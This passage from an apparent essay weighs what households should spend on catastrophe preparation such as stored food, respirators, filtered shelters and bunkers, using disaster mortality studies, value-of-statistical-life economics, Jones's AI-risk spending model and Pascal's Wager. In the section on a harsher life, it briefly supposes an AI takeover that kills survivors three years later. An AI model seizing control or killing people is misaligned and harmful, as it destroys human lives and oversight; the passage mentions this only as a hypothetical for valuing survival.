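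Puerto Rico's power failure lasted much longer. Hurricane Maria destroyed the island's grid in September 2017. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 3,299 randomly chosen households early the next year. Between the hurricane and the end of 2017, the average household spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. The researchers estimated that 4,645 more people died in that period than in the same months of 2016. The interval around that estimate was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the survey recorded only 38 deaths after the hurricane.

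Later estimates were lower. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* gives 2,975 deaths from a study that the Puerto Rican government commissioned, and 3,000 to 3,500 from a review of different methods. The first figure implies that about one in 1,100 residents died because of the hurricane.

Families told Kishore and colleagues that delayed or unavailable medical care had caused about a third of the deaths after Hurricane Maria, and that the storm had directly caused nearly one in ten. In 14.4% of households someone had been unable to get medicine, and in 9.5% someone had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity. A household could have prepared for some of this with spare medicine and a large battery. But *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease*, based on ten Puerto Rican communities, describes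 people who could not refrigerate their medicines. It also describes fuel shortages, which made every other problem worse and would have limited how long a household could run a generator.

Hospitals had the same difficulties. A month after the hurricane, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had their power back, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. People with kidney failure can't store three months of dialysis at home, and dialysis centres also appear to have lacked generator fuel, clean water and working phones. Some had to bring in equipment from the mainland.

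A short power cut can also kill people, even in mild weather. Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours on 28 April 2025. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used death records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout. Over three days, Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted (interval 28 to 300), but there was no clear increase in Portugal. An earlier analysis, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated Spain's excess at 147, but the interval included zero.

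Women aged 85 or older accounted for 98 of the 167 deaths. The increase was no longer clear over the whole week, perhaps because some of the dead were so frail that they would have died a few days later even without the blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou note that four of the eight deaths in the official reports involved substitute sources of heat, light or power.

Frail people were at risk even with staff to look after them. In the Texas storm, 231 of 1,174 nursing homes lost power or water. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compares the change in death rates at these homes with the change at the others, and finds mortality about 0.13 percentage points higher where services failed. *Deaths Related to Hurricane Irma* (Issa, Ramadugu and colleagues, 2018) finds that the worsening of an existing illness was among the most common circumstances of death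 in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina.

A healthy 30-year-old should assume a much lower chance of dying if unprepared than the population average. Someone who relies on an oxygen machine should assume a much higher one, and should probably buy a backup battery before a large stock of food.

### Why past disasters may understate the value of supplies

People who favour large stores can reasonably reply that few people starved in these disasters partly because outsiders could still send food. Puerto Rico could import medical supplies from the mainland, and 41% of the people who left their homes because of Maria moved to the mainland. If a cyberattack shut down a whole country's grid for months, there might be no working region nearby to send help or take people in. Hunger and thirst could then kill far more people than they did in Texas, and stored food would prevent a larger share of the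 deaths.

The size of that share is unknown. None of these studies compared households with and without stores, so they provide no direct evidence that stores save lives. They show which causes of death a preparation would have to address, but the 50% in the worked example is a guess.

### Food and water for days or months

A few days of supplies cost little. The Week lists a 150-serving bucket of dried food at Costco for $100, and ready-made emergency bags for $50 to $4,995. At six servings a day, the bucket lasts one person 25 days. Because the food is dried, much of it needs water and perhaps heat.

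These supplies help during a short power cut or when tap water is unsafe, and they let people stay off icy roads. They don't help someone who has to leave home without them or who needs a hospital.

Storing several months of food is also fairly cheap. Ulrik Horn, a Stockholm entrepreneur who designs shelters, estimates that a year of long-lasting food costs $1,200 per person, based on advice from a food storage specialist. At that price, feeding four people for the 84 days that the average Puerto Rican household went without power would cost about $1,100.

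Water is harder to store. Four people using a gallon a day each would need 272 gallons to last 68 days, which weighs about a tonne. Most households would need a well or a way to make dirty water safe. Horn is unsure how well the vitamins and fats in stored food keep, and recommends being able to grow some plants indoors.

In a severe pandemic, how much a store of food helps depends on what happens before the food runs out. If shops reopen or a vaccine arrives in the third month, three months of food may have saved the household.

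### Respirators

A reusable respirator is a rubber mask with replaceable filters, and a basic model costs a few tens of dollars. US workplace safety regulators assume that a well-fitted half-face model cuts the concentration of particles its wearer breathes by 90%. Most of the particles that get in leak around the edge of the mask, so a beard or the wrong size can ruin the protection.

A respirator that cuts exposure to a tenth may avert fewer than nine-tenths of deaths. A tenth of a large dose may still be enough to infect someone, and the wearer has to take the mask off to eat. They might also catch the disease at home from a relative who had no mask. There is no direct evidence of how many lives household respirators would save in a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19.

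### Filtered shelters

A positive-pressure shelter is a sealed room or tent with a fan that pushes in filtered air. This keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air flows out through any small gap and contaminated air stays out. *CBR Threat protection* (2020), a US government guide to chemical, biological and radiological threats, puts such a room in Class 1. A Class 2 room has filters but little or no extra pressure, so outside air can leak in.

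Henry, the AI researcher who spoke to Business Insider under a pseudonym, planned to build a shelter from a ready-made tent and professional filters. According to Price's article, he expected to pay less than $10,000, including food for three years. At Horn's food price, that budget would cover at most two people, since three years of food for three would cost $10,800. Henry later turned to buying land in California for a more permanent shelter.

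Horn's company, Fonix, has taken advance orders for a shelter priced at $39,000 that holds up to four people. The price covers the inflatable shell, filters, a water steriliser and a waste system. Horn lists other costs separately:

- about $12,000 for off-grid power in a sunny place;
- about $2,000 for a reusable protective suit;
- about $5,000 for a machine that decontaminates people and equipment with hydrogen peroxide vapour.

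The total, including a year of food for four people but not a well or furniture, is about $63,000, or nearly $16,000 per person. Horn also gives a figure below $10,000 per person, but it covers only materials and assumes six people share a plainer shelter.

He designed it for an extreme threat, mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and they might multiply out of control because they would have no natural predators. Horn assumes that the outside air would contain ten million microbes per cubic metre for a whole year, a level that researchers have recorded in dust storms. Four people would need somewhat less than 100,000 cubic metres of air that year, so the filters would face about a trillion microbes. He assumes that even one microbe inside could kill everyone, and wants no more than a 1% chance of one getting in. The filters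 could therefore let through no more than one microbe in 100 trillion.

A single high-grade filter lets through about one particle in 2,000, so Horn places several in a row, and in theory five would be enough. In tests at Los Alamos of filters that removed plutonium dust from factory air, a series let through one particle in a trillion on average and one in ten billion at worst. At the worst rate, about 100 microbes would enter Horn's shelter in a year. He is fairly confident that a longer series would reach his target, but this wasn't shown in those tests.

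The rest of the shelter may be more likely to fail than the filters. A strong gust of wind can overcome the pressure inside, so the tent has to stand in a garage, barn or other building. People who go in or out may carry microbes with them, and the best protective suits Horn found protect far less well than the filters are meant to. The household also has to get rid of up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything flow back. If the fan stops, the shelter loses its pressure and protects no better than a Class 2 room. Horn hopes governments would protect electricity workers, but a household that fears an attack on the grid as well as a pandemic should pay for its own power.

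Nobody has tested the design in a real biological disaster. Horn describes the shelters only as a way to survive until other people make it possible to live outside again. A commenter on his post argued that some existing antibiotics would still kill mirror bacteria, and that the main danger was damage to ecosystems and the food supply, which a shelter can't prevent. If so, the occupants might stay healthy for a year but have no food when they leave.

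Horn sells these shelters, but he thinks protective equipment is a better defence against a disease that spreads fast, and early detection is better against one that spreads before symptoms appear. By his reasoning, a household that mainly fears a fast-spreading virus would be better off with respirators and food than with a shelter.

Horn also considers humanity's survival. He suggests that a few hundred shelters might protect enough people to prevent extinction, but keeping a modern society going would take enough people with the right skills.

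### Remote land

A household can buy access to a remote refuge without buying land. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, describes Fortitude Ranch, a 50-acre site in West Virginia with bunkers, food and weapons. Membership costs $2,000 to $20,000, plus $1,000 per person. Distance from cities could protect people from infectious disease, riots and competition for scarce supplies.

The refuge is useful only to people who get there. A family that lives in a city has to leave before the roads close, which may mean leaving work and school for a false alarm. Moving there permanently solves that problem but puts the family far from hospitals and repair services, even in years without a catastrophe.

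The evidence is mixed on whether moving to the country is dangerous. *QuickStats* (2022) compares rates of death from cold across the United States from 2018 to 2020. Among men, the annual rate was 0.93 per 100,000 in the most rural areas and 0.29 in the centres of large cities. Over ten years, that difference would add up to about 0.6 deaths per 10,000 men and cancel about a sixth of the gain in the worked example. But rural and urban residents also differ in age, income and climate, so moving might not raise a particular man's risk by that much. A full calculation would also include car accidents, slow ambulances and any benefits of country life.

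In Puerto Rico the most remote households waited longest for services. Of these households, 83% had no electricity for the rest of 2017, and 8.8% could not reach emergency services by phone. Yet Kishore and colleagues found no clear link between remoteness and the death rate. Their survey recorded too few deaths to rule out a link, but it does not support the idea that remote places were much safer or much more dangerous.

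### Luxury bunkers

Ron Hubbard, the shelter manufacturer, told Fortune (2024) that his bunkers cost from $20,000 to several million dollars, with an average of $500,000. He says they protect against anything from a tornado to nuclear fallout or a pandemic. According to The Independent, a finished apartment in a former missile silo in Kansas, with nine feet of reinforced concrete around it, costs $3 million. Bunkers by the Czech company Oppidum cost from €7.5 million to $40 million, according to Exame, and the most expensive model has its own power supply and an art vault.

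Thick concrete protects people from blast, radiation and intruders much better than a tent does, but it doesn't make the owner more likely to be home when the disaster begins. Adding a guest room or an art vault doesn't prevent any deaths. If a pump fails and nobody inside can fix it, the occupants may have to open the door while it is still dangerous outside.

Larger sites can partly solve this by gathering people with different skills. Vivos, an American company, has a site in South Dakota with 575 bunkers for 10 to 24 people each, so it could hold several thousand people. That many people might include a doctor and an electrician, but they could help only if they arrived in time and agreed to work for the others.

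### Comparing preparations by their survival gain

The price of a preparation is a poor guide to how much it improves a person's chance of survival. The figures below are invented, and each covers one person over ten years.

| Preparation | Disaster | Chance of disaster | Chance of dying unprepared | Can reach and use it | Deaths averted | Survival gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator and stored food | Severe pandemic | 2% | 5% | 50% | 40% | 2 in 10,000 |
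| Remote cabin | Severe pandemic | 2% | 5% | 30% | 60% | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| Three months of stores | National blackout lasting months | 1% | 2% | 90% | 40% | 0.7 in 10,000 |
| Filtered shelter | Mirror bacteria | 0.01% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0.1 in 10,000 |

On these numbers, a respirator and some food protect slightly better than a remote cabin and cost a small fraction as much. For a man who moved to the cabin permanently, the extra risk of dying from cold might also cancel about a third of his gain in survival, if the national figures applied to him.

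The filtered shelter comes last only because this household thinks mirror bacteria are very unlikely. The bacteria would kill almost everyone without protection, so the shelter's gain rises quickly if the household assigns them a higher probability. At about 0.15% over the decade, the shelter would match the respirator's gain of 2 in 10,000, though it would still cost tens of thousands of dollars more.

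## What an extra chance of survival is worth

A person deciding whether to buy the respirator and stored food has to put a price on a survival gain of 2 in 10,000. People make similar judgments about the risk of death whenever they pay more for a safer car or take a dangerous job for the higher wage.

Economists use such choices to estimate the value of a statistical life. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) note in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* that most of the estimates come from the extra pay workers demand for risky jobs. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more than a safe one, ten thousand people doing it earn an extra $10 million, and on average one of them dies. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, even though each worker only accepted a small risk for $1,000. At the same rate, an extra one-in-a-million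 chance of survival is worth $10, and the respirator and food are worth $2,000.

### From lives to small risks

*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the idea to RAND's work for the US Air Force. In 1949, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers, and recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. Their calculation gave no weight to the lives of the crews. This enraged the Air Force's commanders, many of whom had been pilots, and RAND's economists began to look for ways to account for deaths in an analysis measured in dollars.

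In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling proposed asking what people would pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely, instead of trying to say what a life was worth. He introduced the term "value of statistical life" for the result. He also saw that people behave differently when they know who is in danger. They will send money for a particular six-year-old girl's operation, but they hardly react to news that, without a new tax, hospitals will get worse and a few more patients will die.

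The term has caused trouble ever since, because it sounds like a judgment of what a person is worth. Banzhaf reports that the economist Trudy Cameron wanted to drop it and talk about people's "willingness to swap" money for "microrisks".

Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises it as prices and incomes rise. At $14.2 million, an extra one-in-a-million chance of survival is worth $14.20.

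In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, because the estimates were too uncertain. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, objects that leaving out an uncertain benefit gives the false impression that the benefit is zero. A household would make the same mistake if it refused to buy a cheap mask only because it didn't know exactly how much the mask would help.

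### The micromort

A government can use one average figure for everybody, but a household needs a figure that fits its own wealth and preferences. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, worked out a method for finding one in a 1980 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He defined a micromort as a one-in-a-million chance of death. The respirator and food in the example reduce their owner's risk of death by 200 micromorts over ten years.

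Howard starts by asking how much money a person would demand to take an imaginary black pill that might kill them. His example is a 25-year-old man who spends $20,000 a year and expects to live another 46 years. The man's answers to questions about money, risk and length of life imply that he values a micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, at $2.43 in the prices of the time. He would therefore take a pill with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing him for anything over $243.

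This rate doesn't apply to large risks. The man's price rises roughly in proportion to the risk up to about 1 in 100, then rises faster, and becomes infinite at about 1 in 10. So no sum would persuade him to play Russian roulette, which carries a 1 in 6 chance of death.

Howard then turns to a white pill that removes a risk the man already faces, such as a dangerous operation. For small risks, the man would pay the same $2.43 per micromort. But he can't pay more than he has, so even if he would otherwise certainly die, the most he could raise is $363,000, the cost of buying him an income of $20,000 a year for life. At the small-risk rate, his life would seem to be worth $2.43 million, nearly seven times as much. Howard concludes that it is consistent for a person to refuse any sum for their life and still be limited in what they can spend to save it.

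Personal preparation is like a white pill that works only some of the time. Most of the survival gains in a realistic household's estimates are below 1,000 micromorts, the range in which Howard thinks it is safe to use a fixed price per micromort. By his figures, road accidents exposed the average American to about 270 micromorts a year in 1966, and Howard's man would have paid up to $656 a year to eliminate that risk. The respirator and food save 20 micromorts a year, less than a tenth as many.

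### How much one person would pay

A preparation is worth buying if expected utility is higher with it than without it. The most a person would pay is therefore the cost, *c*, at which the two are equal:

*p* × *u(w)* = (*p* + *d*) × *u(w − c)*

Here *p* is the baseline chance of survival, *d* is the gain in that chance, and *u(w)* is how good it is to live with lifetime resources of *w*, including savings and future earnings. Counting death as zero leaves out heirs but is otherwise harmless, because only the difference between life and death affects the decision, as Sherwin Rosen explains in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (1988).

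Calculating a number from the equation requires a specific form for *u*. A common choice is the natural logarithm, *u(w)* = ln(*w*/*w₀*), which means each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing. The constant *w₀* is the level of lifetime resources at which the person would be indifferent between living and dying. Suppose *w* is $2 million, *w₀* is $20,000 and *p* is 0.9. Then *u(w)* is ln(100), or about 4.6.

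Solving for the payment gives:

*c* = *w* × [1 − (*w₀*/*w*)^(*d*/(*p* + *d*))]

For a gain of 0.1, which would make survival certain, the exponent is 0.1 ÷ 1.0, or 0.1. Raising 0.01 to the power 0.1 gives about 0.631. The person would therefore keep 63.1% of their resources and pay the other 36.9%, or $738,000.

| Survival gain | Value at the small-risk rate | Most the person would pay | Share of lifetime resources |
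|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | $1,020 | $1,020 | 0.05% |
| 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | $10,200 | $10,200 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 (1 in 100) | $102,000 | $98,700 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 (1 in 10) | $1,023,000 | $738,000 | 36.9% |

For small gains, the equation simplifies to *c* ≈ *d* × *w* × ln(*w*/*w₀*) ÷ *p*, or about $10.20 per micromort. The rate hardly changes until the gain reaches 1 in 100. It then falls, because paying for a larger gain leaves the person noticeably poorer, which makes each further dollar harder to give up. A larger gain also makes the person more likely to survive and feel the loss of the money.

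The close match with the round figure of $10 million per life depends on the choice of *w₀*, so it doesn't confirm either number. A micromort is worth about $6.70 if *w₀* is $100,000, meaning that the person would rather die than live on less than that over a lifetime, and about $15.40 if *w₀* is $2,000. Wealth makes an even larger difference. A person with lifetime resources of $500,000 and the original *w₀* would pay about $1.80 per micromort, or $360 for the respirator and food, so the official figure is too high for a household with modest means.

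How much a person should pay for a given gain in their chance of survival also depends on their baseline chance. Someone who is likely to die anyway has less reason to save money, so they should pay more. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect. They illustrate it with Russian roulette, citing research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People would pay more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber gun than to remove one of four, even though each change cuts the chance of death by one-sixth. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that people should pay more to remove one of four. In the logarithmic example, the person would pay 78% of their resources to do that and 54% to remove the only bullet. The effect is strongest when death is otherwise certain, which is the case the spend-everything argument relies on.

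A second effect limits how much one person will pay to remove a large risk. A town near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to remove a danger expected to cause 0.1 deaths, because each resident would pay only a little. A single resident who faced the whole 10% risk would be unlikely to spend that much. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "high-payment" effect, and it is why the last row of the table is so far below the small-risk rate.

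Fear of extinction therefore has two opposing effects on what a household should pay. In the example of the two hypothetical households, the same supplies would raise the frightened household's chance of survival from 70.8% to 70.85%, and the calmer one's from 98.2% to 98.4%. If each household's decision-maker has $2 million, the frightened one would pay about 39% more to avoid each micromort, but the supplies would save that person only a quarter as many micromorts. The frightened person would pay up to about $6,500 for the supplies, and the calmer one up to about $18,600.

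### The best amount to spend

Willingness to pay is the most a person should spend. Someone who pays the full $10,200 for a 1 in 1,000 gain in their chance of survival ends up exactly as well off, in their own judgment, as if they had bought nothing. If they can buy the same gain for $500, they should pay only $500.

Most people can also choose how much protection to buy. The first few hundred dollars might go on a mask and some food, and later purchases usually add less. One simple way to describe this is to let a total spending of *c* dollars buy a survival gain of:

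*G* × (1 − e^(−*c*/5,000))

*G* is the largest gain that any amount of money could buy. The first $5,000 buys about 63% of it, the next $5,000 buys 63% of what is left, and so on. This function is an assumption about how preparation works, since nobody has measured how survival rises with spending. The best amount is the one that maximises expected utility, which is the person's chance of survival with that gain multiplied by ln((*w* − *c*)/*w₀*). With the same $2 million and the same baseline chance of 0.9, the results are:

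| Largest possible gain (*G*) | Value of the gain from the first dollar | Best amount to spend | Gain it buys | Most the person would pay for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.20 | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2.05 | About $3,600 | 5.1 in 10,000 | About $5,200 |
| 1 in 100 | $20.50 | About $15,000 | 95 in 10,000 | About $94,000 |

The person should keep spending as long as the next dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of survival. When *G* is 1 in 1,000, the first $1,000 buys 181 micromorts, worth about $1,850. The fourth $1,000 buys 99, worth about $1,020, and the fifth buys only 81, worth about $830. The best total to spend is a little over $3,500.

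When *G* is 1 in 10,000, even the first dollar buys only 20 cents' worth of survival, so the person should spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile when *G* is just under 5 in 10,000. Well above that level, the best amount to spend rises more slowly than *G*. Raising *G* tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, raises the best amount only about fourfold, because the first $15,000 buys most of the available protection.

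The advice to spend nothing depends heavily on the $5,000 in the formula. If the useful goods are cheap enough that the first $100 buys 63% of the possible gain, a person with a *G* of only 1 in 10,000 should spend about $230. The advice to spend nothing is therefore an argument against expensive preparations for someone who thinks even the best of them would raise their chance of survival by only 1 in 10,000, but not against masks and tinned food.

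The smooth curve also fits some purchases badly. A half-built sealed shelter protects nobody, so the first dollar spent on one doesn't improve the buyer's chance of survival. For such purchases, the buyer can compare the full price with the most they would pay. At the invented gain of 0.1 in 10,000, Horn's shelter is worth about $100 to the person in this example. It would have to raise their chance of survival by about 16 in 10,000 to justify its full price of nearly $16,000 per person.

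### A harsher life, and money for heirs

These sums value the life that preparation saves as if it were an ordinary one, but the added years would all come after a catastrophe. A survivor might be hungry, ill or in danger, and might have lost most of the people they loved.

One way to allow for this is to multiply the survival gain by a fraction, *q*, for how good life after the catastrophe would be compared with ordinary life. If the person thinks it would be half as good, a gain of 1 in 1,000 counts as 1 in 2,000, and the most they would pay falls from $10,200 to about $5,100. They could also use the logarithm to choose *q*. By that measure, a survivor left with the equivalent of $100,000 in lifetime resources would have about 35% as much wellbeing as someone with $2 million, so the same gain would be worth about $3,600. If the person thinks life afterwards would be worse than death, they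 shouldn't pay anything to survive into it.

If the quality of life afterwards is lower, the best amount to spend can fall much more than the ceiling does. When *G* is 1 in 1,000, halving the value of life afterwards cuts the best amount from about $3,600 to little more than $100. The gain was only about twice the level at which spending becomes worthwhile, so halving it leaves it barely above that level.

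The value of surviving also depends on how long the survivor then lives. Suppose an AI killed the survivors three years after a takeover. Someone who would normally have expected to live another 40 years, and who values each year equally, would value a 1-in-1,000 chance of those three years at about $770.

These corrections can go the other way. Parents who expect their children to survive may badly want to be there to look after them, however unpleasant life becomes. Others might find a purpose in helping to rebuild. It is up to each person to choose their own *q*, and people are probably bad at predicting how they would feel after a disaster that nobody has experienced. Howard addressed a related problem in *On Fates Comparable to Death* (1984) by adding a value for small risks of severe lifelong disability to the value for small risks of death. A household could use the same approach for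 a preparation that might leave someone alive but badly injured.

Wanting to leave money to others usually also lowers the amount a person would pay. Pratt and Zeckhauser use a more general equation in which money still has some value after its owner dies. Suppose the person thinks that dying and leaving a given sum to others is a fifth as good as living with that sum. They would then pay about $8,000 to raise their chance of survival by 1 in 1,000, instead of $10,200, because death is less of a loss to them and because, if they die anyway, the money they spent can't go to others.

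That calculation assumes the heirs survive to inherit. In an extinction scenario they would die too, so the money would have no value to anyone. If all the deaths that preparation can't prevent happen in extinction scenarios, the figure rises slightly, to about $8,200. Pratt and Zeckhauser also mention people whose families depend on their earnings. Such a person might think an extra dollar would be worth more to the family after the earner's death than before it, which would be a reason to buy life insurance before spending money on a bunker.

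### What a whole society should spend

Much larger sums appear in the economics of AI risk, but they are not advice to households. The best-known calculation is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. It starts from the usual value of $10 million per life. At that rate, each American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual national output per person, about $85,000. The logarithmic example gives nearly the same answer, $98,700.

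Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to reduce deaths from a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He argues that a similar effort could be worthwhile if many experts are right that AI poses at least as large a risk. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

His model has a single typical person who divides each year's income between consumption and prevention. Extinction either happens or doesn't happen once, at the end of a period of ten years. In the main case:

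- the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on prevention;
- unlimited spending could remove half of that risk;
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

As in the household example, each dollar spent removes less risk than the one before. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on prevention every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

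| Change from the main case | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or the money did too little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," but he thinks it is far more than anyone spends now.

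The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful. In the main case, spending can remove at most half a percentage point of risk, and spending a year's GDP removes half of that, or a quarter of a point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, so by this simple check the spending isn't worth it. The model's result seems to differ because it treats ten years of spending as a single period but measures the value of life in years of consumption, which makes the spending look too cheap.

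Jones's broader argument can still hold if the risk is larger. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with his other assumptions unchanged, spending a year's GDP would remove 1.25 percentage points of risk, worth $125,000 per person. Counting future generations would also strengthen the case. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. Using standard cost-benefit analysis, they argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give no special weight to the distant future.

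A household couldn't use Jones's percentages to decide how much to spend on supplies, even if they were exactly right. The spending in his model goes to prevention, and it is worthwhile for each person because everyone else is spending too. If one American spent $10,000 on prevention and the other 340 million or so spent nothing, that person's chance of survival would rise by about one 340-millionth as much as if everyone had spent the same amount.

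The model also covers only extinction. Stored food does not reduce that risk, so by Jones's rule a society should spend nothing on it. A household that earned $100,000 a year and spent 15.8% of it on shelters and supplies would spend $158,000 over ten years. If all that money raised one person's chance of surviving by 2 in 10,000, the person with $2 million would value that gain at about $2,050.

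## Does any chance of survival justify spending everything?

The person with $2 million in the earlier examples should spend between nothing and about $15,000 on preparation, depending on how much the money could improve their chance of survival. Supporters of the spend-everything argument think it is a mistake to weigh survival against money in this way at all.

In about mid-2023, someone the Alignment Forum index lists only as "prepper" posted a guide to preparing for "AGI doomsday" and defended it against critics in the comments. Prepper wrote that if even one scenario offered an "off chance of human survival", that would justify "literally spending all your time and resources on it", and that anything less would be suicidal.

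In the same reply, the author said that humanity would very probably survive and that hostile AGI was unlikely. The author suggested a much smaller budget of "reasonable amounts", such as 2,000 euros, for the disruption that might come before then. The person with $2 million would pay about that much to raise their chance of survival by 2 in 10,000.

The critic who had started the exchange agreed that a chance of survival justifies spending everything, but did not plan to buy supplies. The critic thought preparation was very unlikely to save anyone from an AI that controlled most infrastructure, and so preferred to put all available effort into preventing AGI.

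*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* takes a similar attitude. Its motto is "You live forever or die trying", and it advises preparing even if a hostile AGI seems inevitable, though it also recommends helping with research to prevent one.

None of these writers gives a full argument. Their conclusion could rest on the claim that survival is infinitely valuable, that it outranks every other good, or that money is useless to the dead, which is the hardest of the three to answer.

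### Infinite value

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God because, if God exists, believers gain an infinitely good afterlife. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so believing has infinite expected utility, while not believing has only finite expected utility. A prepper could similarly argue that survival is infinitely valuable, so any chance of it is worth more than any amount of money.

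*Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) shows that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if all his premises are true. Someone could toss a coin and believe in God only if it landed heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as believing outright, and so does believing only if a lottery ticket wins. Even going for a beer has infinite expected utility, because there is some chance that the drinker will come to believe anyway.

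The result is the same for shelters. If survival has infinite utility, a household with a 90% chance of survival already has infinite expected utility, and raising the chance to 90.1% doesn't increase it. Every option, including doing nothing, has the same expected utility, so the household has no reason to buy even a mask. Hájek concludes that this way of using infinite utility must be wrong, because it would make all practical reasoning useless. It would also mean that surviving in comfort with one's family was no better than surviving alone and in pain.

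Bradley Monton defends the Wager against the coin-toss objection in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*. A prepper might similarly argue that someone whose coin landed tails would face the same choice again a minute later, and would have to keep tossing until they bought the shelter. But this argument wouldn't rule out doing nothing, which also has infinite expected utility.

The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing whatever makes the prize most likely. Hájek shows that this extra rule is unnecessary if we use the mathematician John Conway's "surreal" numbers, in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. If survival is worth the infinite number ω, a 90.1% chance of it is worth 0.001ω more than a 90% chance, and 0.001ω is larger than any finite amount. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) offers another solution, which uses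 the value of outcomes relative to one another.

These repairs avoid the tie, but they give survival absolute priority, so any increase in the chance of survival, however small, outweighs any amount of anything else.

### Survival above everything else

Hájek also describes a way to give one good absolute priority over all others without using infinite numbers. Each option gets two scores, and the second matters only when options tie on the first, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Here the first score would be the chance of survival and the second would cover everything else in life.

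This ranking is consistent, and it does favour giving up any luxury for any survival gain. But it violates continuity, a standard condition on rational preference. Continuity requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C, with a real chance of each, is exactly as good to them as B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet this condition and a few others chooses as if maximising expected utility on a finite scale. In *Pascal’s Wager*, Chang counts the conflict with their theory among the main problems with infinite utility.

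Let A be living and having a cup of coffee, B be living without the coffee, and C be death. Most people prefer A to B and B to C, and most will cross a road for a coffee. If crossing carries a 1 in 100 million chance of death, the person with $2 million would pay about 10 cents to avoid that risk. Someone who breaks the condition by putting survival above everything else must stay at home, however good the coffee and however small the risk, and could never drive to a friend's wedding for pleasure.

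A defender of putting survival first can reply that continuity is a mathematical convenience and that nobody has shown reason requires it. Some goods may outrank others. The defender can also call the road example unfair, because people who never go out become lonely and unfit, and may die sooner. Walking to a café might therefore improve someone's overall chance of survival, in which case putting survival first would allow it.

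This reply works for only some pleasures. If two cafés were equally good for the person's health and one was a few metres closer, the person would always have to choose the closer one, even if they hated it. They could avoid this by ignoring risks below some threshold, such as one in a million. But then they should also ignore survival gains below the threshold, which means giving up the claim that any chance of survival justifies spending everything.

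Even someone who cared only about surviving wouldn't want to spend everything on a shelter, because they would still need money for rent, food and medicine if the catastrophe never came. A household that emptied its bank account for a bunker might lower its overall chance of living through the next ten years. At most, putting survival first supports spending all available money on staying alive, and a catastrophe is only one of the things that could kill someone.

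Nobody survives for ever, so the person also has to choose a year to survive until. The purchases that maximise the chance of reaching 2030 may not maximise the chance of reaching 2070.

### Money is useless to the dead

The strongest version of the argument doesn't assign an unusual value to survival. It compares what happens with and without the preparation:

- If the person dies despite having prepared, the money they spent costs them nothing, because they could not have used it anyway.
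- If the preparation saves them, they gain a life in exchange for money that would otherwise have been useless to them.

So it seems that they can't lose by spending everything.

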